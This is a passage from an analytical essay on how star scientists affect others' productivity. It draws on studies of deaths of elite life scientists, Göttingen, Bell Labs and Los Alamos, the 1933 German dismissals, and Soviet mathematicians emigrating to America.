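The fall of 20.7% is consistent with the 5 to 8% in the earlier study, which counted everything the coauthors published. The later study counted only their papers in a narrow subfield, and some collaborators presumably moved to other topics, which would reduce their output in the subfield more than their total output.

It also helps with a question the earlier study left open, which is whether coauthors who worked on the star's topics lost output because they missed her ideas or because the topics went out of fashion without her. Outsiders were more interested in these topics after her death, so a change in fashion is a less likely explanation.

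The newcomers' papers were also unusually successful:

| Citation rank among papers of the same year | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The changes in the first three rows are too small to distinguish from chance. The growth comes almost entirely from papers in the top quarter. It is fastest in the top 1%, but such papers are rare, so a 38% increase adds only a few to any given subfield. Some of the extra citations may come from the newcomers' original fields, whose members are more likely to notice a paper by someone they know.

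The additional papers are close to the centre of the subfield in subject, but they draw on other literature. The number of papers that cite nothing from within the subfield rose by about 14%, while the number that do cite it didn't increase. The additional papers also cite more recent work. Most of their authors were newcomers who had published little or nothing in the subfield, rather than the star's old competitors. Many were experienced scientists from neighbouring areas. Azoulay and colleagues also calculated disruption scores for the new papers and found no sign that they were making the earlier work obsolete.

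### Why outsiders had stayed away

If newcomers had good ideas for the subfield, too few stars were in a position to block them through grant review or journal editing to explain why they waited until the star died. Only three of the 452 stars had sat on an NIH panel in their last five years, and only three others had edited a journal, while the effect spans thousands of subfields. (The earlier study counted about five panel members among just 112 stars, so the two studies presumably used different definitions.)

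Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders didn't want to compete with someone so dominant. After the death of a star with above-median citations, papers by non-collaborators in the star's subfields rose by 13%, compared with 4% for less cited stars. The gap was larger when stars were divided by NIH funding, with increases of 18% for those above the median and 1% for the rest. Outsiders might expect a well-funded laboratory to reach any good result first. In that case, the star's resources deterred them even though the star had not rejected their grant applications.

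After the death of one of the more cited stars, papers by non-collaborators rose by 14% in subfields where few or none of the star's former collaborators sat on NIH panels, but didn't rise where more of them did. They also rose more in loosely connected subfields (22%) than in those where the papers were all closely related (7%). These are only correlations. Subfields with powerful insiders may differ from others in many other ways, and most of the differences could be due to chance.

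Deterrence harms science only if the outsiders would have done better work in the star's subfield than they did elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues found no increase in the newcomers' total output. The newcomers wrote papers in the dead star's subfield instead of on other topics. If we only count papers, D in the formula for counterfactual contribution (the work that the star's presence discourages) is therefore positive for the subfield but close to zero for science as a whole. It may still be positive there if we consider quality, since many of the new papers were highly cited. To know, we would have to compare them with the papers that the same people would otherwise have written.

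### Planck's remark about funerals

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth "does not triumph by convincing its opponents", but wins because they eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. People usually shorten this to the joke that science advances one funeral at a time, and Azoulay and colleagues conclude that their results lend the idea some credence.

The findings support part of Planck's claim, since the death of a dominant scientist changes who works on a topic and which ideas they bring to it. But Planck was talking about people who refuse to accept a new theory, and the study didn't measure what the stars or their collaborators believed. The newcomers' papers didn't generally contradict earlier work. Azoulay and colleagues note that studies of how scientists received revolutionary theories have found little evidence that established researchers accept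 them more slowly than beginners do.

Most of the increase in papers by outsiders followed the deaths of stars who died relatively young. When a star died at an advanced age, the increase was small and uncertain. This is also awkward for the usual reading, in which ageing scientists are the main obstacle to younger ones. That reading would lead one to expect the opposite, unless most of the older stars had lost their dominance years before they died.

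This evidence also doesn't show that science would be better off if stars retired early. The comparison begins in the last years of a star's career, so it leaves out the decades in which she may have created the subfield. The influx was also largest where her research was already losing momentum. A dominant figure might help a young field by getting everyone to use the same methods, and the prospect of leading a field may persuade people to take risks. All of this evidence comes from the life sciences. In a field that depends on a few expensive machines, whoever controls them may well decide who takes over.

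### Adding up the loss

The 5% loss is the average effect on a single coauthor. To get the effect of one star, we have to add up the losses of everyone she influenced, so a small loss per coauthor doesn't mean that the best scientists hardly matter.

The average coauthor in the 2010 study produced about 19 impact-weighted units a year, equivalent to roughly five of their earlier papers at about 3.8 units each. A 5.3% loss is about a quarter of a paper a year, which nobody would notice in a single publication record, but across 47 coauthors it comes to about 12 papers a year. By comparison, the average star had written 140 papers, or about five a year if her career had lasted 30 years.

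| | Papers lost per year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Coauthors' papers without the star | 12 | 120 |
| The star's own papers | 5 | 50 |

Both of Azoulay's studies omit the second row. The 5.3% excludes every paper with the star's name on it. The 8.2% includes the papers she would have written with these coauthors, but only as part of the coauthors' output. The study of subfields removes the star's papers from the counts so that the counts don't fall just because she has stopped writing. This is right for measuring how other people respond, but neither study measures the star's whole contribution. Her own papers belong to O in the formula, and R, the share that others would have produced anyway, is a separate question.

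The figure of 12 papers is very rough. Given the confidence interval above, it could be anything from about 2 to 23. It also includes a paper twice if two of the star's coauthors wrote it together. If that were true of every missing paper, the real loss would be six a year, still slightly more than the star wrote herself.

Science as a whole probably loses less than this. When a coauthor fails to get a grant or a place in a good journal, somebody else gets it, and the study doesn't measure that person's gain. But coauthors keep what they learned from the star while she was alive, so their loss after her death understates what she gave them. The study also leaves out students, foreign colleagues and people she helped without writing a paper with them.

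The total loss also varies enormously from star to star, because it is the number of coauthors multiplied by the average loss per coauthor. The 112 stars had between 3 and 178 coauthors each. If a highly cited star has 150 coauthors who each lose 11% of their output, the total loss equals the entire output of 16 or 17 coauthors. If a less cited star has 10 coauthors who each lose 3%, the total is less than a third of one coauthor's output, so the first loss is 55 times the second. This assumes that stars with many coauthors don't help each of them less. Some evidence supports that assumption, since leaving out the seven stars with 120 or more coauthors makes the average loss slightly smaller. The difference between 11% and 3% is less certain, but the number of coauthors alone would make the two losses differ by a factor of 15. Spillovers therefore seem to be heavy-tailed too, and the gaps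 between scientists may be wider than their own papers suggest.

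## What made Göttingen, Bell Labs and Los Alamos so productive?

If star scientists improve the work of the people around them, a place that gathers many stars should produce more than they would apart. The study of coauthors who had lost a star gives this idea little support, because output fell no more among coauthors at the star's own institution than among those elsewhere. But the typical coauthor had written only one paper with the star, while people in the most famous research groups talked to each other every day. The usual examples are the University of Göttingen before 1933, Bell Telephone Laboratories in the middle of the century, and Los Alamos during the Second World War.

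### Göttingen before 1933

Göttingen is a small German university town whose rise owed a lot to the recruiting of Felix Klein, a mathematician who arrived in 1886. With the help of Friedrich Althoff, the official in charge of Prussian university appointments, Klein recruited David Hilbert in 1895. Hilbert was 33 and became one of the most influential mathematicians of his time. When Berlin tried to hire him in 1902, he stayed on condition that Göttingen create a chair for his friend Hermann Minkowski. In 1904 Klein added Carl Runge in applied mathematics and Ludwig Prandtl, a founder of modern aerodynamics.

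Klein and Hilbert also invited Emmy Noether, in 1915, because they needed her knowledge of algebra to understand Einstein's new theory of gravity. The university wouldn't let a woman qualify as a lecturer until 1919, so she taught courses announced under Hilbert's name. In 1918 she published a proof that every continuous symmetry of a physical system has a corresponding conserved quantity. If the laws stay the same over time, for example, the total energy stays constant. In the 1920s she changed much of algebra while living on a small teaching allowance.

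The state paid the professors, and Klein raised additional money from industry. From 1898 an association of manufacturers helped pay for institutes of applied physics and mathematics. A bequest funded a prize for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and while the prize went unclaimed, the interest paid for visiting lecturers, including Niels Bohr in 1922. Richard Courant, a former student of Hilbert who took over much of Klein's organising, persuaded a Rockefeller charity to fund a new mathematics building, which opened in 1929. The theorists needed little equipment beyond a good library, but they needed money for assistants and visitors.

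Professors at Göttingen chose their own problems. Max Born, who took over theoretical physics in 1921 and got the experimentalist James Franck appointed alongside him, worked on the failures of the existing quantum theory, which couldn't explain atoms with more than one electron. In 1925 his assistant Werner Heisenberg, aged 23, found a way to calculate using only the frequencies and intensities of the light that atoms emit. In his scheme, a times b could differ from b times a. Heisenberg didn't know what to make of this, but Born recognised the rule as the multiplication of matrices, which he had learned as a student. Born, Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan worked out the full theory within months. This is a very clear case of a spillover, since Born supplied the mathematics that Heisenberg needed to develop his idea.

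Still, Heisenberg's success wasn't due to Göttingen alone. He had trained under Arnold Sommerfeld in Munich and had just spent several months with Bohr in Copenhagen. Erwin Schrödinger published an equivalent theory from Zurich in 1926, without a comparable group around him. Berlin had Max Planck, Albert Einstein and Max von Laue, who were more famous than the physicists in Göttingen, but the new theory didn't start there. Göttingen's productive period ended with the dismissals of 1933.

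### Who invented the transistor?

Bell Labs, which belonged to the telephone company AT&T, didn't stand out from the best industrial laboratories in 1930, according to Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great*. General Electric had the future Nobel laureate Irving Langmuir, and Du Pont's chemists would soon invent nylon. Bell's reputation rests above all on the transistor, a small device that uses a weak electrical signal to control a stronger one. Long-distance telephone lines needed such devices to amplify calls, and had previously used vacuum tubes, which were bulky and fragile and wasted power.

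Mervin Kelly, who became director of research at Bell Labs in 1936, started hiring young physicists when hardly anyone else wanted them. Universities paid science PhDs $1,500 to $1,800 a year, and one historian counted only four research openings for physicists in American industry in 1937. Kelly hired William Shockley from MIT. Shockley, who later counted his colleagues' papers, was attracted by the presence of Clinton Davisson, who had shown at Bell that electrons can behave as waves. Walter Brattain, a skilled experimenter, had been there since 1929. In 1945 Shockley persuaded Kelly to hire another theorist, John Bardeen.

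*The Link Between Science and Invention* (Nelson, 1962), an economist's case study based on laboratory records and conversations with staff, describes the work of Bell Labs' solid-state physics group, which included Shockley's team. The group had about half a million dollars a year, enough for 20 to 30 scientists. Probably less than half of them worked on semiconductors, so the two years before the first transistor may have cost under half a million dollars. That figure excludes the work of Bell's metallurgists and a great deal of wartime radar research that the group could build on.

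A semiconductor, such as germanium or silicon, conducts electricity less well than a metal. Two kinds of carrier move charge through it. Electrons are negative, and "holes", the gaps left by missing electrons, behave like positive charges. Traces of other elements determine which kind is more common. In n-type germanium, electrons are the majority carriers and holes the minority, and in p-type germanium the reverse is true. The British physicist Alan Wilson had published most of the necessary theory in 1931, but researchers thought almost entirely about the majority carriers, while the transistor also depends on the minority carriers.

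Shockley's design used an external electric field to change the number of mobile electrons in a piece of semiconductor. His calculations showed that this should amplify a signal. When the group tried it in 1946 and 1947, the effect was about a thousandth of the predicted size and sometimes in the wrong direction. Bardeen proposed that the electrons were stuck at the surface. He and Brattain then ran a series of experiments to test this explanation and find a way around the problem.

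In December 1947 Brattain put a gold plate on a slab of germanium, expecting a thin layer of oxide to insulate them from each other. His procedure failed and left the gold touching the germanium, a mistake that Riordan and Hoddeson (1997) consider a critical step towards the transistor. With two metal contacts close together on the germanium, Bardeen and Brattain found that connecting one circuit increased the current in the other. This amplifier, the point-contact transistor, worked on a different principle from the one Shockley had in mind. The natural explanation was that holes were flowing through n-type germanium from one contact to the other.

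Once Shockley saw that minority carriers mattered, he designed a better device, the junction transistor. It has a thin p-type layer between two n-type layers, and a small change in the middle layer's voltage controls a large flow of electrons through the device. Nelson remarks that the point-contact transistor was partly an accident, whereas for the junction transistor "the theory was the invention".

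The theory was no use without very pure and regular crystals, however. Before the war the Bell chemist Russell Ohl had tested more than a hundred materials, settled on silicon, and got two metallurgists to help him purify it. After 1947 Gordon Teal and John Little learned to pull single crystals from molten germanium, and William Pfann invented a new way to refine it. Bell had a reliable junction transistor by 1951. John Pierce, another of Kelly's recruits, said that without the earlier advances in materials nobody would have had "a ghost of a chance" of making a transistor. Nelson estimates that about thirteen people played a major part, three of whom, Shockley, Bardeen and Brattain, shared the Nobel Prize in 1956.

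Kelly's share of the credit is harder to judge. In Nelson's account, Shockley pressed for a bigger effort in 1945 and convinced Kelly and others. Invention & Technology gives Kelly the leading part, because he hired the physicists, let a few of them choose their own semiconductor problems from 1938, and reorganised the department after the war. These accounts could both be true. Kelly also seems to have made a mistake after the discovery, when he had Bardeen and Brattain drop their research to help draft patent applications, which left the field open to Shockley. Bardeen moved to the University of Illinois in 1951, and there did the work explaining superconductivity that earned him a share of a second Nobel Prize.

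Other groups were working on nearly the same problem. Robert Pohl at Göttingen had demonstrated amplification in a crystal of potassium bromide in 1938, although it worked too poorly to be useful. Karl Lark-Horovitz's group at Purdue University prepared very pure germanium, and Nelson thinks its research might have led to the transistor. He argues that a laboratory also needs somebody who badly wants to build a device, as Shockley did. That is plausible, but such explanations are easy to find in hindsight.

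### Freedom and a monopoly's income

Kelly and his colleagues didn't set out a plan for inventing the transistor. The group's early reports give its purpose as learning about semiconductors and don't mention amplifiers. Nelson thinks this looseness was a strength. A scientist often senses that a line of work is promising long before she can explain why, so a manager who insists on reasons will make worse choices than she would. People also need to be free to drop their own work when a colleague has an interesting problem, as Bardeen did for Shockley. Nelson admits, though, that he found few specific examples of this informal help.

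The freedom at Bell Labs had limits. Bell hired no geneticists and few organic chemists, so people rarely worked on anything far from what was useful to a telephone company. In 1932, Karl Jansky was looking for sources of static in radio calls when he discovered that some of it came from space. His discovery founded radio astronomy, but management wouldn't let him continue the work. *Business Week* wrote in 1954 that the freedom was partly an illusion, because Bell chose people who would want to do what it needed.

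AT&T could wait decades for research to make money because it had a near-monopoly on American telephone service. Any improvement in telephones was likely to be profitable eventually, and no competitor could exploit it first. Bell Labs physicists worked on lasers and optical systems from the 1950s, and AT&T built its national fibre-optic network in the 1980s. An ordinary company might not have funded that research, even if it had judged it just as promising, because a rival could have used the results.

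The monopoly also brought restrictions. To settle an antitrust case in 1956, AT&T gave up its existing transistor patent rights and agreed to stay out of the computer business. By then Bell was also losing its advantage in recruiting physicists, who had plenty of other offers and could get rich at a start-up but not at Bell. Integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip, came from Fairchild Semiconductor and Texas Instruments.

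In 1984 another antitrust settlement split off AT&T's local telephone business into seven regional companies. About 3,000 of Bell Labs' 22,000 employees left to form a research company for them. Bell Labs stayed with AT&T, and its budget and staff could still grow. But AT&T now had to compete for customers, and in 1990 the head of research, Arno Penzias, reorganised the laboratory around the company's short-term needs. A second reorganisation followed in 1995. Robert Dynes, a leading expert on superconductors, left for a university and complained that research was now judged by its relevance to the business.

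This suggests that Bell's output depended on secure income as well as on its people, many of whom were still there when the policy changed. The evidence would be stronger with a count of important results before and after 1984, and a comparison with a similar laboratory whose parent company kept its monopoly. Bell had already been losing ground in electronics for almost thirty years, so the break-up can't have caused all of the decline.

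### Los Alamos and the factories

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, designed its weapons at Los Alamos in New Mexico. The scientific director, Robert Oppenheimer, had taken his doctorate under Born at Göttingen. He recruited Hans Bethe to run the theory division, and he also recruited Enrico Fermi, Edward Teller and the 24-year-old Richard Feynman. The mathematician John von Neumann came as a consultant. Recruiting was easier than in peacetime because many scientists were looking for war work, and some of the best were refugees with a strong reason to want Germany defeated.

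Most of the Manhattan Project was outside Los Alamos. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) breaks down the project's cost through the end of 1945, and the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* gives the populations of the towns where its workers lived.

| Site | Main task | Cost | Share of total | Residents in 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | Enriching uranium | $1,188 million | 63% | 75,000 |
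| Hanford | Making plutonium | $390 million | 21% | 15,000 (Richland) |
| Los Alamos | Designing the bombs | $74 million | 4% | 6,000 |

The gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, which separated uranium, cost about seven times as much as Los Alamos. Perhaps half a million people worked on the Manhattan Project during the war. The 6,000 residents of Los Alamos included families and support staff, so the scientists there were probably less than 1% of everyone involved. Even so, Los Alamos cost about 150 times as much as the two years of semiconductor research before the first transistor.

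The army had chosen the goal, but the scientists at Los Alamos had to find out which problems stood in the way. The worst appeared in 1944, when Emilio Segrè's group found that plutonium from reactors gave off too many stray neutrons for the planned design, which would have fired one piece of plutonium into another. The reaction would have started too early and fizzled. The alternative was implosion, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides at once, and Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around it. If implosion had failed, the $390 million spent at Hanford would have produced no usable bomb during the war, so a few people at the cheapest of the three sites greatly affected the value of the rest.

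It is hard to say who was essential to the implosion bomb at Los Alamos. Richard Tolman raised the idea of implosion in 1942, but Seth Neddermeyer usually gets the credit because he argued for it in 1943, when most of his colleagues were sceptical, and began the experiments. Von Neumann and Teller saw that a more violent implosion would compress the metal and work much better, and George Kistiakowsky took over the explosives work when Neddermeyer's progress was too slow. James Tuck, a British physicist, suggested the explosive lenses that shaped the shock wave, and von Neumann helped to design them. Colleagues named the solid core after Robert Christy, though some accounts also credit Rudolf Peierls. With so many contributors, losing any one of them might have delayed the bomb by months or hardly at all.

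Credit is just as hard to divide between Los Alamos and the factories, because the bomb required both. By one estimate, the Soviet project employed about 600,000 people, even though spies had given its scientists the design of the American plutonium bomb. Knowing how to solve the physicists' hardest problem evidently didn't save much of the labour of producing the fissile material.

Germany had Heisenberg and Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of nuclear fission, but its wartime nuclear project never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The project had a tiny fraction of the American budget, and many of the country's best physicists had left. Its failure is therefore equally consistent with the view that talent needs money and the view that Germany no longer had enough talent.

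### Choosing cases by their success

Invention & Technology notes that Bell Labs "can be cited in support of virtually any point one cares to make" about research, from the need for a strong leader to the need for loose control. The same is true of Göttingen and Los Alamos. People study all three because they succeeded, which makes it very difficult to learn what caused their success.

To learn how often gathering brilliant people leads to great discoveries, we would have to know about the laboratories where it failed, and few people write histories of those. Suppose that three laboratories had brilliant staffs and made great discoveries. If no other laboratory ever had such a staff, then gathering brilliant people worked every time. If 297 others did and achieved little, it worked one time in a hundred. The histories of the three successful laboratories would be the same in both cases.

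Unlike Los Alamos, Göttingen and Bell Labs had neither a wartime deadline nor billions of dollars, so a group can do extraordinary work without them. All three places had very able people, enough money for the problem at hand, and problems that were ready to be solved. Because these factors were always present together, the cases can't show how much each one mattered, or whether talent would have achieved much without the others. The label "ready to be solved" is also suspect, because we mostly apply it after a problem has been solved. Nelson does report that many semiconductor researchers expected a breakthrough before it came, but he was writing more than a decade later.

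Groups that had talent and money but achieved less are more informative. Shockley left Bell and in 1955 founded his own semiconductor company, financed by the businessman Arnold Beckman. The Computer History Museum's *William B. Shockley (1910-1989)* quotes him as saying he had recruited "the most creative team in the world". But he was a difficult manager, and he put much of the company's effort into a switching device that never sold well. In 1957 eight of the staff left to found Fairchild, where within about two years Jean Hoerni invented the manufacturing process behind modern chips and Robert Noyce used it to design an integrated circuit. These were largely the same people in the same field, and they did far better once they had chosen a different problem and no longer worked under a star researcher.

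Einstein had security, freedom and brilliant colleagues at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton from 1933 until his death in 1955, but he spent much of that time looking for a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism and didn't find one. In the early 1950s, Tuck led an effort at Los Alamos to get controlled energy from nuclear fusion. The laboratory had excellent physicists, generous government funding and more experience of such work than almost anywhere else, but neither his first machine, the Perhapsatron, nor its successors there led to a working power station.

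## What happened when many leading scientists left at once?

Histories of famous laboratories can't show how much a group of stars contributed, because nobody can observe the same laboratory at the same time without them. The German government created something close to that comparison in 1933, when it dismissed scientists for their ancestry or politics. Some university departments lost half their staff, while others lost nobody. About sixty years later, the collapse of the Soviet Union had roughly the opposite effect on the United States, bringing in hundreds of excellent mathematicians within a few years.

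### The dismissals of 1933

On 7 April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to remove Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included most German professors. According to Waldinger's *Quality Matters* (2010), one Jewish grandparent was enough for dismissal, even for a baptised Christian. The law at first exempted people who had held their posts since 1914, had fought at the front in the First World War, or had lost a father or son in it. Many of those exempted left anyway, and new laws in 1935 ended the exemption.

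German universities dismissed about 15% of their researchers in 1933 and 1934. Onozuka (2012), in a Japanese review of Waldinger's work, gives a range of 13 to 18% for physics, chemistry and mathematics, the subjects Waldinger studied. Mathematics was at the top of that range, losing 41 of 224 university teachers.

The mathematicians who lost their posts averaged 43 years old, seven years younger than those who stayed, and were cited far more often. For each person, Waldinger took the articles published in leading journals from 1925 to 1932, counted the citations those articles received over the next 50 years, and divided by eight to get a yearly figure. The dismissed averaged 3.71 and the others 0.93. By this measure, the dismissed were 18% of the mathematicians but accounted for 47% of the field's output. Some of those citations date from after the émigrés had become prominent abroad, which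 may exaggerate the gap.

Fifteen of the 33 mathematics departments lost nobody. Berlin lost 5 of its 13 mathematicians. Göttingen, which Klein and Hilbert had built up over decades, lost 10 of its 17, including Courant, Noether and the logician Paul Bernays. When the Nazi education minister asked Hilbert at a banquet in 1934 how mathematics in Göttingen was doing now that it was free of Jewish influence, Hilbert replied that there was "really none any more".

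The dismissals make a good natural experiment. Onozuka notes that most researchers hadn't known whether a colleague had a Jewish grandparent, so they had probably treated those later dismissed like anyone else. The better departments did lose more people, but Waldinger reports that affected and unaffected departments had followed similar trends before 1933. Most posts also stayed empty for years, because the state didn't want to pay both a dismissed professor's pension and a successor's salary.

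### Students who lost their professors

Waldinger first asked how the dismissals affected doctoral students. His data cover all 690 people who received a doctorate in mathematics from a German university between 1923 and 1938. Students at the ten best departments had better careers than the rest, but the professors may not have been the reason, because talented students often moved to Göttingen or Berlin to finish their degrees and might have done well anywhere.

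He therefore used only the differences in faculty quality that the dismissals had caused. In this instrumental-variable estimate, he first predicted each department's average faculty quality from the dismissals alone. He then compared that prediction with what happened to the students, controlling for permanent differences between departments and for anything that affected all students in a given year. The second control should cover most of the Nazi government's other policies, because it ran the universities centrally.

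The method can also separate the effect of losing good professors from the effect of having fewer professors. Aachen lost three of its seven mathematicians, but the average quality of its staff rose because the three had been cited less than the others. Königsberg lost two of five, and its average fell. Average quality rose in ten of the 18 departments that lost anyone.

The effects of faculty quality were large. The table shows what students gained when their department's average quality was one standard deviation higher.

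| Outcome for the student | Average student | Effect of better faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Dissertation published in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Later became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Any lifetime citations | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

Disruption may explain part of this. A dissertation took about three years, so a student who graduated in 1935 had usually started under professors who then left. Almost all of those professors had gone abroad and couldn't keep supervising. But Waldinger controlled for the number of students per professor, so disruption would explain the results only if losing a distinguished professor was more disruptive than losing an ordinary one. That is possible, but it would suggest that students got more from the distinguished ones. The results also stay the same when Jewish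 students are excluded, so they don't depend on those students' hardships.

Some of the four outcomes are better evidence than others that scientific work was lost. Germany had a limited number of professorships, so if a student from Göttingen missed out on one, someone from another university probably got it. Lifetime citations are better evidence, although they also depend partly on having a post.

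### Colleagues who stayed

Although professors seem to matter a great deal to students, Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, found no evidence that losing colleagues from their own department made scientists less productive, even when those colleagues had been outstanding. He compared scientists who had lost department colleagues with scientists who hadn't, using data on all physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938.

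An earlier version of *Peer effects in science*, from 2009, also looked at co-authors, wherever they worked, and did find an effect. Losing a co-author of average quality reduced an average scientist's productivity by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. Waldinger's summary of the published version mentions only the result for local colleagues, so the co-author result deserves somewhat less confidence.

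Both results resemble what happened when American life scientists died. The German co-authors lost more than the 5 to 8% found in America, however, perhaps because scientists in the 1930s had fewer co-authors and each one mattered more. The break was also more complete, since those who left and those who stayed almost stopped working together.

The local effect was probably missing because the average mathematics department had only about seven members. They had to teach the whole subject between them, so they usually worked on different topics, and a colleague who could help with a proof might be in another city.

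Colleagues may still help each other even though the comparison found no measurable effect. Those who stayed may have lost good advice but gained a larger share of the department's assistants and money, and these changes could cancel out. In the formula for counterfactual contribution, the comparison measures spillovers minus discouragement (S − D), which can be zero even when both are substantial.

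### Scientists compared with buildings

A department that loses the best-cited fifth of its staff also loses their work, so it can decline even if everyone who remains is as productive as before. In 2016 Waldinger published a third study, which followed the output of whole departments over the long run and compared the effects of the dismissals with those of Allied bombing, which destroyed university buildings during the Second World War.

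| Loss | Short-run fall in department output | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of scientists | 0.2 standard deviations | Persisted |
| 10% of buildings and equipment | 0.05 standard deviations | Did not persist |

If departments produced 100 papers on average, with a standard deviation of 50, a department that lost a tenth of its scientists would produce 10 fewer papers, and one that lost a tenth of its buildings would produce 2.5 fewer. Losing stars reduced output by much more. Waldinger's explanation is that stars attract other successful scientists, so a department that lost one in 1933 also lost some of the people it would have hired later.

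This comparison doesn't show that a university should spend its money on people rather than laboratories, because 10% of the people may not cost the same as 10% of the laboratories. The lasting difference also depends on what happened after the war, when a university with enough money could put up a new building but most of the émigrés had already made their careers abroad.

When leading scientists leave, a department also loses the people they would have attracted, so its loss is larger than the loss to science as a whole. If a gifted young physicist chose Munich because Göttingen had lost its leading figures, Göttingen's output fell and Munich's rose. Total output fell only if the physicist did worse work in Munich or gave up physics.

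### German chemists in America

Most of the scientists Germany lost continued their careers elsewhere. Roughly 133,000 German Jews had fled by 1944, including about 2,400 academics. *German Jewish émigrés and US invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) examines how the chemists among them affected American inventors. The study focuses on chemistry because companies can readily patent a new compound or process, whereas much of the émigré physicists' work was secret and produced few patents.

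Moser and colleagues compared American patents between the research fields of German chemists who had moved to the United States and the fields of other German chemists. Both sets of fields were German strengths, so a general American effort to catch up with Germany should have affected both equally. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31% more in the émigrés' fields. For example, if patents in the comparison fields had risen from 100 to 150 a year, those in the émigrés' fields would have risen from 100 to about 197.

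Émigrés might have chosen fields because they were already about to grow in America, rather than causing that growth themselves. Moser and colleagues therefore also used the fields in which the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when none of them could have been choosing with an American career in mind. This analysis confirmed a substantial increase.

The growth came from people who were new to these fields. American inventors already working in them didn't become more productive. That fits with the German results, in which experienced colleagues seemed to gain little from a distinguished neighbour and students gained a lot. But some of the new inventors might otherwise have patented in other fields. If a chemist moved from dyes to plastics because of an émigré, some of the additional plastics patents replaced dye patents, and the 31% increase in these fields overstates how many patents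 the country gained.

This seems to conflict with the finding from the life sciences, where outsiders entered a subfield after its star died. Perhaps an émigré with new methods gives outsiders something to build on, whereas someone who has dominated a small subfield for years leaves them little to do. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

### Soviet mathematicians in America

For most of the twentieth century, the Soviet government restricted its mathematicians' contact with the West, opening their letters and deciding what they could publish abroad. American and Soviet mathematics therefore developed in different directions. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics.

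This separation ended around 1990. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, counted 1,051 Soviet mathematicians who emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. Those 336 were about 1% as numerous as the 29,392 American mathematicians in the data, but from 1992 to 2008 they published an average of 27 papers each, compared with 7 for the Americans. In the ten fields where Soviet mathematics had been relatively strongest, the émigrés' share of American papers rose from almost nothing to about 12%.

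American mathematicians learned something from their Soviet colleagues. Persi Diaconis of Harvard told the *New York Times* in 1990 that he had asked everyone in America who might know about a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years, and had then asked a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, whose countrymen had done a lot of work on such problems. Across the profession, the share of American citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled. Even papers from before the collapse received about 40% more of these citations than expected from the earlier trend.

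#### Measuring the overlap

The Soviet arrivals could have helped or harmed Americans who worked on similar subjects, so Borjas and Doran measured how similar each American's work was to Soviet mathematics. They divided mathematics into 63 fields, calculated what share of a person's papers fell into each, and correlated these shares with the Soviet ones. Among the most prolific Americans, Avner Friedman had a correlation of 0.63, Richard Bellman 0.42 and Frank Harary −0.04. They then estimated an equation of this form:

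$$\text{papers per year} = \theta\,(T \times \text{overlap}) + \text{person} + \text{year} + \text{experience}$$

T is 1 from 1992 onwards and 0 before, so θ is the change in yearly output associated with overlap after the Soviets arrived. The other terms account for differences between people, years and career stages.

The estimate of θ is −0.133. This means that over the 17 years from 1992 to 2008, someone whose work overlapped perfectly with Soviet mathematics would publish about 2.2 fewer papers than someone whose work was unrelated to it. Borjas and Doran point out that this is a third of the average American's 6.8 papers. But even Friedman's work was far from overlapping perfectly. With a correlation of 0.3, the loss would be about 0.7 papers, or a tenth of the average.

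The raw trends support the result. Before 1990, the quarter of American mathematicians whose work most resembled Soviet mathematics had been publishing slightly more each year, and afterwards their output dropped sharply. They also wrote fewer papers that became major successes, and the less established among them more often moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing. The end of the Cold War may have contributed to the decline in other ways, for instance if these fields had relied more on defence money, but such an effect would have to match the Soviet pattern of specialisation quite closely.

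#### Fixed posts and journal pages

The Americans could lose out even though the ideas were useful, because the number of jobs hardly grew. People from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union received 13% of new faculty posts in the 1991–92 hiring season, and 12% of new American PhDs in mathematics were unemployed in 1991. Reshetikhin himself took a post at Harvard.

Suppose a field has ten research posts, and everyone in them writes two papers a year. If two newcomers who each write five papers a year take two of the posts, the two people they displace lose their careers, but the field now produces 26 papers a year instead of 20.

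Now suppose the journals have room for only 20 papers, so they reject the weakest six. If the eight remaining incumbents wrote all six, their published output falls from 16 to 10, although they work as hard as before. Readers' limited attention can have the same effect. A reasonably good article that people would once have read and cited goes unread when better ones appear beside it.

Borjas and Doran used other countries to separate competition for jobs from competition for journal space. Some countries received few émigrés, but mathematicians there submitted papers to the same international journals as everyone else. Borjas and Doran concluded from the differences between countries that both kinds of competition had reduced output.

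Students with a Soviet émigré as adviser had more productive careers than other students at the same university. Students whose American advisers worked on Soviet-style topics did worse, and their total losses exceeded the gains of the émigrés' students.

### Losses for some and gains for others

Borjas and Doran found that the shortfall in the Americans' papers was about equal to the number of papers the émigrés wrote in the United States. The 336 émigrés published roughly 9,100 papers between 1992 and 2008, so the shortfall comes to about 0.3 papers for each of the 29,392 Americans. Most of them would hardly have noticed, while those in the affected fields lost several times as much. In the formula C = O − R + S − D, the discouraged work, D, would be about as large as the émigrés' own output and spillovers combined, leaving almost no gain in American papers.

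American mathematics may still have gained knowledge. If journal space limits the number of papers, better papers would replace weaker ones, and a count of papers would miss the improvement. Citations would show only some of it, because papers also compete for space in reference lists. The study is therefore strong evidence that talented newcomers can displace others, but weaker evidence that they add nothing.

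The other studies each count one group of people and leave out others who may have gained or lost at the same time.

| Who or what was counted | Result | What the count may miss |
|---|---|---|
| German doctoral students | Worse careers | Other candidates got the professorships |
| Colleagues in the same department | No clear change | A larger share of local resources may hide a loss of advice |
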